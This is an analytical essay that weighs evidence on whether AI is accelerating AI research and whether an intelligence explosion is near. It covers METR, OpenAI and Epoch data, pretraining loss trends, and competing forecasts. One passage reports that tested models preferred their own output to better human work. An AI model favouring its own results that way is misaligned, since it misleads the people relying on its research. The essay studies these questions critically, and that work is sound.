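If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers much more than twofold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve both because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, better methods have to supply all the extra progress.

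Suppose better methods used to supply half the progress. For total progress to double in speed while the other half stays the same, better methods have to come three times as fast, or two and a half times as fast if they used to supply two-thirds. Finding them takes both researchers and chips for experiments. In the moderate Cobb-Douglas case, where researchers and chips are equally important, research effort rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the effort takes nine times the labour. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra estimates that it would take four to nine times the labour.

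She then raises the figure to about ten, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. AI's contribution therefore has to keep growing just to hold progress at twice the old pace.

The result is very sensitive to the weights. Ho and Whitfill guessed that computing power accounts for two-thirds of research effort, not half. With that weight, researchers would have to work between 16 and 27 times as fast to produce the same gain in methods, even if new ideas didn't get harder to find. That seems a lot for a company whose AI still can't do the most important work unaided. Either computing power matters less than Ho and Whitfill guessed, or something other than AI labour explains more of the speed-up than METR thinks.

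Cotra finds some support in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who say that AI makes them about twelve times as productive. This is weak evidence, partly because people are poor judges of their own speed. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but there is less reason to think that people have become better at judging their own speed. METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in May and concluded that a staff survey showed little, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

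Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote much of it. The company warns that this multiple is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what the figure implies. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time writing code, and research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If AI made coding instant, they could spend all their time on the other work and get twice as much done, using twice as much code. They would have no use for eight times as much. Assuming a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, Kwa (2026) found that researchers sped up by a factor of more than two in every model he tried. Others at METR disagree with him, and his result depends mostly on that assumption. When code takes almost no effort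 to write, people write code they would not have bothered with before. A reader of Kwa's note suggested that engineers may be testing more ideas in code while finding good ones about as often as before.

### What OpenAI's agents finish by themselves

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks without human help, grouping the tasks by how long they would take a person. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March.

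The agents' success rates varied widely by type of task. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Efficiency in the economic models includes running AI models with less compute, and Tadepalli found that efficiency was the quantity most likely to hold back an explosion.

The 46% covers only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, so it is not the share of AI research that AI now does. If it were, and if the agents' work took no time and people had to do everything else, research would go 1/(1 − 0.46), or about 1.85 times, as fast as with no agents, compared with 1.3 times for the March figure of 23%. The true gain is probably smaller, since people have to notice the failures and redo the work. The rise from 23% understates the agents' improvement if researchers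 gave them harder tasks as the year went on, and overstates it if researchers learned which tasks were hopeless and stopped assigning them.

Part of the rise may reflect more spending. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October, and the heaviest users used up to $23,000, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). An agent that can try a task many times will finish more tasks than one that runs on the same model but can try only once. In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", but two months later it still described people as central to AI development.

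### Epoch AI's test on its own work

All these figures come from inside the companies or depend on their data. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) describes a test that Epoch AI ran itself in November. Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the answers by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. None of the models met that standard on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

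Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two are roughly equal on Epoch's own index of test scores. Two models with similar index scores can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are for research. AECI is the same kind of index, so it could also mislead, in either direction.

How the models fell short matters more for self-improvement than their scores do. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A model with this bias would sometimes keep the wrong result if it tried several changes and selected the best. Laboratories can often use a test score to make that selection, but no such score exists for whether a research question is worth asking. Epoch studies trends in AI and does not train leading models, so the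 same models may do better at an AI laboratory's work, where more tasks have a measurable answer.

### A sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), released on 22 November, presents a different kind of record. A language model first learns to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Its loss at the end of that stage measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Perplexity expresses this loss as a number of equally likely options, so a model with a perplexity of two is as unsure, on average, as someone guessing between two such options.

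OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, reported results for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these results. The logarithm of perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second. Based on the usual scaling laws, which describe how loss responds to more computing power and data, researchers would have expected a slowdown.

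The sevenfold change may have a more ordinary explanation than the start of an intelligence explosion. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that the bend coincides with a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had also struggled for about two years to scale up its pretraining. On this account, the company solved its problems, applied everything it had learned in the meantime, and then made full use of chips it had previously underused. Steady research progress would then appear as a line that is too flat, followed by one that is too steep. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks it should be the default explanation. If it is right, the steep line should flatten once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

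Loss also leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve scientific problems and write code, among other things. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, noted this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where he published his own company's curve. In a research note of 5 December, METR staff tried to explain why OpenAI's loss breaks its trend while two indices of capability, ECI and MCI, do not. They suggested that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR offers this only as a hypothesis, and until somebody tests it, we shouldn't count the loss data as a second confirmation of what METR found at Anthropic. The loss data concern another company and another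 quantity, and an index much like AECI does not show the same bend.

### Three processes that look alike at first

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, the doubling could be a one-time gain, like the speedup a compiler can get from compiling itself. It could be the start of a rise that depends on the company buying chips and hiring people ever faster. Or it could be the start of a self-sustaining rise, which would continue even if the company stopped buying chips and hiring people. Only the self-sustaining rise is the software feedback loop that leads to an intelligence explosion.

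The table gives invented figures for the pace of progress in each case, as a multiple of the pace before AI began to help. In the fourth year, the company stops adding chips and staff.

| Year | One-time gain | Rise that depends on chips and staff | Self-sustaining rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 (no new chips or staff) | 1.5 | 3 | 6.8 |

The evidence of late 2026 corresponds to the first row. Another year of data would help less than the table suggests, because the measurements are rough. If the errors are proportionally as large as METR's, a true value of 2 could be measured as anything from about 1.6 to 2.9, and a true value of 3 as anything from 2.4 to 4.4. By the third year, the ranges for 2 and 4.5 no longer overlap, and a one-time gain would be easy to recognise.

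More years of data would not distinguish the other two cases while chips and staff kept growing. A company could tell them apart by freezing both for a year, but none is likely to do so. A cheaper test would be to give two similar teams the same chips and deadline, one with the newest AI and the other with the previous generation. The company would compare the methods they find and repeat the test with each new generation. Nobody has published such a series of tests, but if the newer AI's advantage kept growing on a fixed supply of chips, that would be direct evidence of a self-sustaining rise.

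Growth in chips and staff doesn't necessarily invalidate the comparison with earlier years. If computing power grew fivefold every year both before and after October 2025, it contributed equally to both periods and can't explain why progress was faster in the later one. This is why METR checked whether training compute had started to grow faster. But resources can produce an acceleration even if their total keeps growing at the same rate.

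Progress can also speed up when companies move computing power to a new use. The forum commenter Popst suspects that AI is accelerating temporarily because companies are expanding expensive methods from a very low starting point. Reinforcement learning is an example. If a company's total computing power stays the same and the share spent on reinforcement learning rises from 1% one year to 10% the next, that part of training grows tenfold. The company can repeat the tenfold increase only once, by going to 100%, and after that reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total. Popst adds that Epoch's index had already nearly doubled its rate of improvement in 2024, well before AI could have been much help to researchers, so the index has accelerated sharply at least once for some other reason. METR's baseline starts in March 2024 and includes most of that faster period, which makes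 the further doubling more impressive but does not explain it.

Combined figures for a whole industry can mislead too, because total growth can accelerate when no single company's growth does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd looked at the revenue of leading AI companies, which pays for their chips. It grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Yet OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold throughout. Similarly, if one company has revenue of 100 that grows 3.5-fold a year and another has revenue of 10 that grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

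### What the doubling implies for the feedback loop

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks METR's results are more informative about how soon AI will take over AI research than about what happens afterwards. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he divides the self-improvement loop into three links: better models have to provide more research labour, more labour has to produce more total research effort, and more effort has to produce better models.

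He now thinks the link from better models to labour is much stronger than he had believed, since a moderate rise in the index came with a large rise in useful work. He has changed his mind only a little about the link from labour to total effort. Progress roughly doubled without faster growth in computing power, which is evidence against the view of some economists that a shortage of chips would cancel almost any gain in labour. The shortage could still slow progress later, and some improvements may appear only in models larger than any company can yet train. He also thinks the link from effort to better models is slightly stronger, because some of the recent speed-up came from progress being easier, as with reinforcement learning.

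Davidson points out that doubts about whether AI caused the speed-up strengthen another link in the argument. If AI did not cause it, ordinary research must have become more productive than anyone expected, which would help AI researchers too. This holds only if the productive period lasts. A backlog like the one gw describes, or a shift of computing power like Popst's, makes research look productive for only a year or two. Davidson concludes that an explosion has become more likely but "still could go either way".

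### Naam's case for diminishing returns

Six weeks before METR's assessment appeared, the writer and futurist Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that AI improving AI will run into diminishing returns, with each further gain requiring more resources than the last.

The doubling of the pace of progress at Anthropic does not refute Naam. If Cotra is right, it took about ten times as much labour, which is what diminishing returns look like. But he needs to show that returns diminish too quickly for the loop to keep going.

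One criticism is that his graphs may have the wrong axes. Suppose that every ten points on some index take ten times as much research as the previous ten. On a graph of points against research, the curve flattens and progress appears to be stopping. But the same curve is compatible with either accelerating or fading progress, because it leaves out how much research the better model can do, which is what drives the self-improvement loop. If a gain of ten points lets the same chips do twenty times as much research, the supply of research grows faster than the amount needed for the next gain, and progress accelerates. If it lets them do only five times as much, progress fades.

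This criticism removes one argument against an explosion, but it doesn't support the case for one. To correct Naam's axes, somebody would have to measure how much useful research a model does at each level of the index. Anthropic's count of code and OpenAI's success rates are early attempts, but neither measures the quality of the ideas.

### Who produces the numbers

Salvaggio distrusts AI companies' claims about self-improvement partly because the companies stand to gain from them. A company looks like a very good investment if its product seems about to improve itself without limit. Cotra notes that Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI.

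The companies also control most of the evidence. OpenAI selected and assessed its own tasks. Anthropic decided what METR could publish. Bot Mutiny reports that partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR has said it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. It also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to one member of the team, who declined. A colleague without the same conflict reviewed the work.

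These are good reasons to want a second opinion, but they don't show whether the figures are too high or too low. Anthropic's public statement in August was more modest than its private estimate. A company that admits to crossing its own danger threshold invites stricter rules, so it has a reason to play down the speed-up as well as a reason to boast of it. Salvaggio's suspicion also applies less to Epoch's test, on which the models fell short, and to the AECI scores, which would be harder to inflate than a staff survey. It applies most to the judgement that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, because Anthropic removed the evidence for it.

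## How should a claim about an intelligence explosion be judged?

By the end of 2026 some forecasters expected AI to take over AI research within about a year, while a paper from late 2025 held that the evidence had refuted the whole idea. Six questions help to judge claims like these:

1. What quantity does the author expect to grow?
2. Has anyone tested the theory near the range where the author applies it?
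3. Which parameter would reverse the conclusion, and how well have people measured it?
4. Which dated, intermediate predictions does the author make?
5. How likely is it that the argument is flawed?
6. What observation would change the author's mind?

The order matters because we can't check whether anyone has measured a quantity until we know which one the author means, and a dated prediction about a vague quantity can't be proved wrong.

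### Two opposed claims

On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. A company with such an AI would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without AI. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given the superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

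METR's assessment of Anthropic did most to change their minds, because it implied that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Their computer model simulates many possible futures in which AI first automates coding and then research taste, which means judgement about which experiments are worth running. They kept only the futures that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, and the median arrival date in these was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later. They checked the model against simpler extrapolations:

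| Trend that the group extended | Arrival of the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Gain in research speed per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Automation of research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

El Louadi took the opposite view in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (30 November 2025), finding no instance of the process Good had described. Systems built to improve themselves had levelled off after a round or two, and humans had come up with every major advance since 2023. Developers were also spending more each year for smaller gains, and El Louadi took this to refute the explosion's core mechanism. El Louadi also thought that talk of superintelligence distracts people from surveillance, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few companies.

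### What quantity does the author expect to grow?

AI can improve in one respect without improving in another. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They had about the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127, largely because of reinforcement learning. Tracking only loss would have missed this improvement. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, adds that arguments for a fast explosion often conflate growth in knowledge with growth in intelligence. Luuk calls one system more intelligent than another if more of its proposals survive testing when both have the same knowledge and computing power.

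The AI Futures Project defines its milestones clearly. No company will actually have to choose between its AI and its staff, but we can at least ask researchers which they would choose. The forecast's weakness is that it covers both skill at AI research and skill at everything else, while METR's evidence concerns only AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that many people who expect slow progress doubt the step from the first to the second. They think the need to collect data in other fields will hold AI up. For example, a superhuman AI researcher could still have to wait months for the results of a drug trial. METR's findings at Anthropic don't address this objection.

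El Louadi uses three quantities: pretraining loss, points on a knowledge test and dollars spent. None of them measures AI's ability to improve AI, which must grow for Good's argument to work.

### Has anyone tested the theory near the range where the author applies it?

A theory deserves more trust when it is applied to cases close to those people have checked. The AI Futures Project extrapolates fairly little in time, using about a year of data on the faster pace to forecast a little over a year ahead. It extrapolates much further in capability, from AI that in October 2026 still needed people for the most important parts of training a model to AI that doesn't need people at all.

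If METR is right, the model's recent three-month forecast was also badly wrong. In August, even the version with Kokotajlo's assumptions gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November.

El Louadi's main graph shows loss falling in a straight line from 2012 to 2025, without the bend that an explosion would produce. The graph labels this line as observed, but El Louadi explains that it comes from a calculation. The inputs were the growth of training compute, C, and a scaling law that relates compute to loss, L:

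L = a × C^(−α)

Here a and α are constants. If C grows by the same percentage every year, the logarithm of L must fall by the same amount every year. The line would be just as straight if real models' losses had stalled or plunged, so it can't show that there was no bend.

OpenAI later published measured losses, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found a sharp bend in them in February 2026. The losses support El Louadi's description of a slow, steady decline in the years before that. They also show how soon such a description can become outdated, even if the bend turns out to reflect a backlog of human research.

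Sixty years without an intelligence explosion are weak evidence against one, because the machine that was supposed to start it did not exist during that time.

### Which parameter would reverse the conclusion?

A forecast is no more reliable than the measurement of the number it is most sensitive to. For the AI Futures Project, this is the speed-up that AI has caused. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and it guessed that AI caused 80% of the extra speed. AI accounts for a speed-up of 2.6 if the total is 3 and AI caused 80% of the extra speed, but only 1.15 if the total is 1.3 and AI caused half, which is less than the figure the group used for May.

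There are other explanations for much of the extra speed. The 2024 acceleration in Epoch's index came too early for AI agents to explain. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist attributes it to OpenAI's introduction of reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, but Anthropic may have gotten the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. If so, its progress should settle at the new pace, whereas a self-sustaining process would speed it up further.

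Tadepalli suspects that computing power for experiments explains about as much as AI labour does. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in compute for experiments. In a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the growth of compute for experiments would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. A company whose researchers become more productive also has good reason to give them more chips.

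Tadepalli had earlier attributed the whole speed-up to AI labour by assuming that AI made Anthropic's researchers seven times as fast. Tadepalli now finds this implausible, because it implies that the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep using the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies the latest AI makes researchers only about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by 10–12%. The survey leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, and it concerns a different company. Even so, the gap between 1.3 and 7 shows that no one has a good measurement of how much AI speeds up researchers.

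Small differences here also shift the predicted dates a lot, as Mowshowitz (2026) says of exponential forecasts in general in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

El Louadi's conclusion depends on whether AI's ability to do research grows faster than the cost of the next improvement, but he measured only the cost. Annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached the top. A smaller gain in points can also remove a larger share of the remaining errors. Raising the score from 44% to 60.1% would remove 29% of them,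 while raising it from 90% to 93.6% would remove 36%.

Even if El Louadi had measured costs perfectly, their rise would not refute the mechanism, because r can be above 1 while ideas get harder to find. El Louadi expected costs to fall as models automated their own improvement, but people did nearly all the research in those years. The figures therefore show that companies used money and labour to make progress, as we would expect before AI could do much of the work.

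### Which dated, intermediate predictions does the author make?

A forecast about the distant future can be tested soon only if it includes intermediate predictions. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for predicting powerful AI by early 2027, but asks for more precise forecasts with intermediate steps. Redwood estimated about a 6% chance that Anthropic would be right.

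The AI Futures Project does well on this test. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described an intelligence explosion in stages, with numbers others could check. They chose 2027 because they considered it the single most likely year, though they thought a later date more likely than not. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median was 2028, his colleagues' medians were as late as the early 2030s, and readers should treat the scenario as faster than about 80% of possible futures.

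*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February 2026 that progress on the AI 2027 scenario's quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. By July, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the figure at 75%. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario's descriptions of AI agents held up well, since coding agents became valuable and assistants for tasks such as ordering dinner found few users.

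In February, the group estimated that the speed-up of AI research, the most important number in the scenario, was behind schedule. They thought AI had helped researchers about as much by the end of 2025 as the scenario had assumed for its opening months. In November, based on METR's estimate, they put the speed-up five months ahead of schedule. AI did improve a great deal in between, but such a large swing also suggests that nobody could measure the speed-up well on at least one of those dates.

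The new forecast for 2027 is easy to check, but its failure would be only weak evidence against the forecasters. If AI doesn't beat the experts before 2028, a sceptic who gave it a 5% chance of doing so will have given the actual outcome 95%, while a forecaster who gave it a 35% chance will have given the outcome 65%. That favours the sceptic by a factor of only 1.5, or 2.7 against a forecaster who gave AI a 65% chance. If AI does beat the experts by then, the result favours the forecasters by a factor of 7 to 13.

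El Louadi makes no dated predictions. El Louadi recommends giving a low probability to a near-term catastrophe but doesn't specify the probability or the period, so no event short of the catastrophe could count clearly against the recommendation.

### How likely is it that the argument is flawed?

Every forecast needs an allowance for argument risk, and a record of earlier mistakes helps us judge how large to make it. Lifland and Kokotajlo have been open about their errors, which makes the errors easier to find, but some were serious. They report that a graph published with *AI 2027* contained an error. Measured progress on long coding tasks was only 66% as fast as the curve on that graph, but slightly faster than the curve the model should have produced. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also admitted "huge weaknesses" in how they had used the length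 of such tasks to predict when AI would take over coding. Nobody knows what length of task would be enough, or whether any length would. The three forecasters added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

The failure in August matters more. If you had thought the model 80% likely to be roughly right, and other accounts of AI progress gave METR's result a 20% chance, your confidence in the model should fall to 44% or less, because the model gave that result at most a 4% chance. By keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's result, the group assumed that the model was right and that its settings had been too cautious. The model may instead be wrong in a way that makes its predicted date too early or too late. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion.

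Most of their simpler extrapolations rely heavily on evidence from Anthropic, so a single mistake about that company could affect several of them at once. Together, they therefore offer less support than the same number of independent extrapolations would.

El Louadi's argument has clearer faults. El Louadi assumes what the graph of loss is supposed to show, and the graph of spending uses a test whose scores can't rise above a fixed maximum. El Louadi also quotes a supposedly exhaustive review by "McKenzie et al. (2025)" that calls the hypothesis irrelevant to current training methods, but the paper's reference list doesn't include it. These faults leave almost no support for the claim that the hypothesis has been refuted, but they aren't evidence that an explosion is likely.

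### What observation would change the author's mind?

Someone who can't answer this question may be defending a position that no evidence could affect. The AI Futures Project has answered it in practice by moving its dates in both directions. Its dates moved later after *AI 2027*, and by early 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was late 2029. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* brought that median forward to mid-2028. A group that revises so readily is easier to trust, although its latest date may soon change too.

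El Louadi asks for concrete evidence that others can replicate but doesn't say how much would be enough. El Louadi also discounts experiments in which people choose the goal or the search method, which would exclude almost anything a human-run laboratory could produce. But the paper's conclusion includes a concession that data up to 2025 don't rule out a later acceleration, which is hard to reconcile with the claim to have refuted the mechanism.

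One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) said they would be impressed if an AI invented a new approach to the later stages of training and showed that it worked on a model with 30 billion parameters. Another would take an explosion more seriously if models got better at judging research ideas in fields they had not been trained on.

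### What expert opinion adds

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, having invited 182. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth.

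Most of the researchers at AI companies saw a clear path to automating their own work through steady improvement. Academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles. Fifteen participants, both optimists and sceptics, distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones.

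The participants gave several reasons for the divide. People inside the companies had watched AI overcome one supposed limit after another, and their managers encouraged them to discuss self-improvement. Academics remembered decades of broken promises about AI, and some feared that colleagues would take them for cranks if they raised the subject. But people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies have to impress investors.

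This makes it hard to count opinions as evidence. Seven employees who share the same information and incentives don't provide seven independent judgements, and neither do nine academics with the same habit of doubt. The sample was small and far from random, and ten of the participants came through personal contacts or recommendations. The interviews also took place before the acceleration that METR measured. They are useful mainly for the reasons participants gave, which we can check without deciding whom to trust. For example, we can check whether AI has become better at choosing research ideas.

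Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of AI progress. Skilled general forecasters underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is a good reason to distrust a forecast that AI will soon stall. It is weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, since someone can predict next year's test scores well and still be wrong about what happens once AI does the research.

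### When a claim passes some tests and fails others

A good result on one test can't make up for a bad result on another, because each test checks for a different mistake. A precise date doesn't help if the forecast depends on a number that nobody has measured well. When a claim passes some tests and fails others, we should usually believe a weaker version of it.

El Louadi has not refuted the idea of an intelligence explosion, but it was reasonable to say in November 2025 that nobody had demonstrated sustained self-improvement without people. A year later this was still true of the most important parts of AI research. The AI Futures Project has shown that AI might replace the best AI researchers in 2027, and that anyone who dismisses the possibility needs a good reason. It has not shown that this is more likely than not, because much of the speed-up its forecast depends on could have other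 explanations. Its forecast that AI will surpass experts in every field has even less support, because it also needs evidence from outside AI research.

People making plans can act on these weaker conclusions. Mowshowitz recommends preparing both for superintelligence in 2027 and for a much later arrival, and says a plan that works in only one of these cases is not a good plan.
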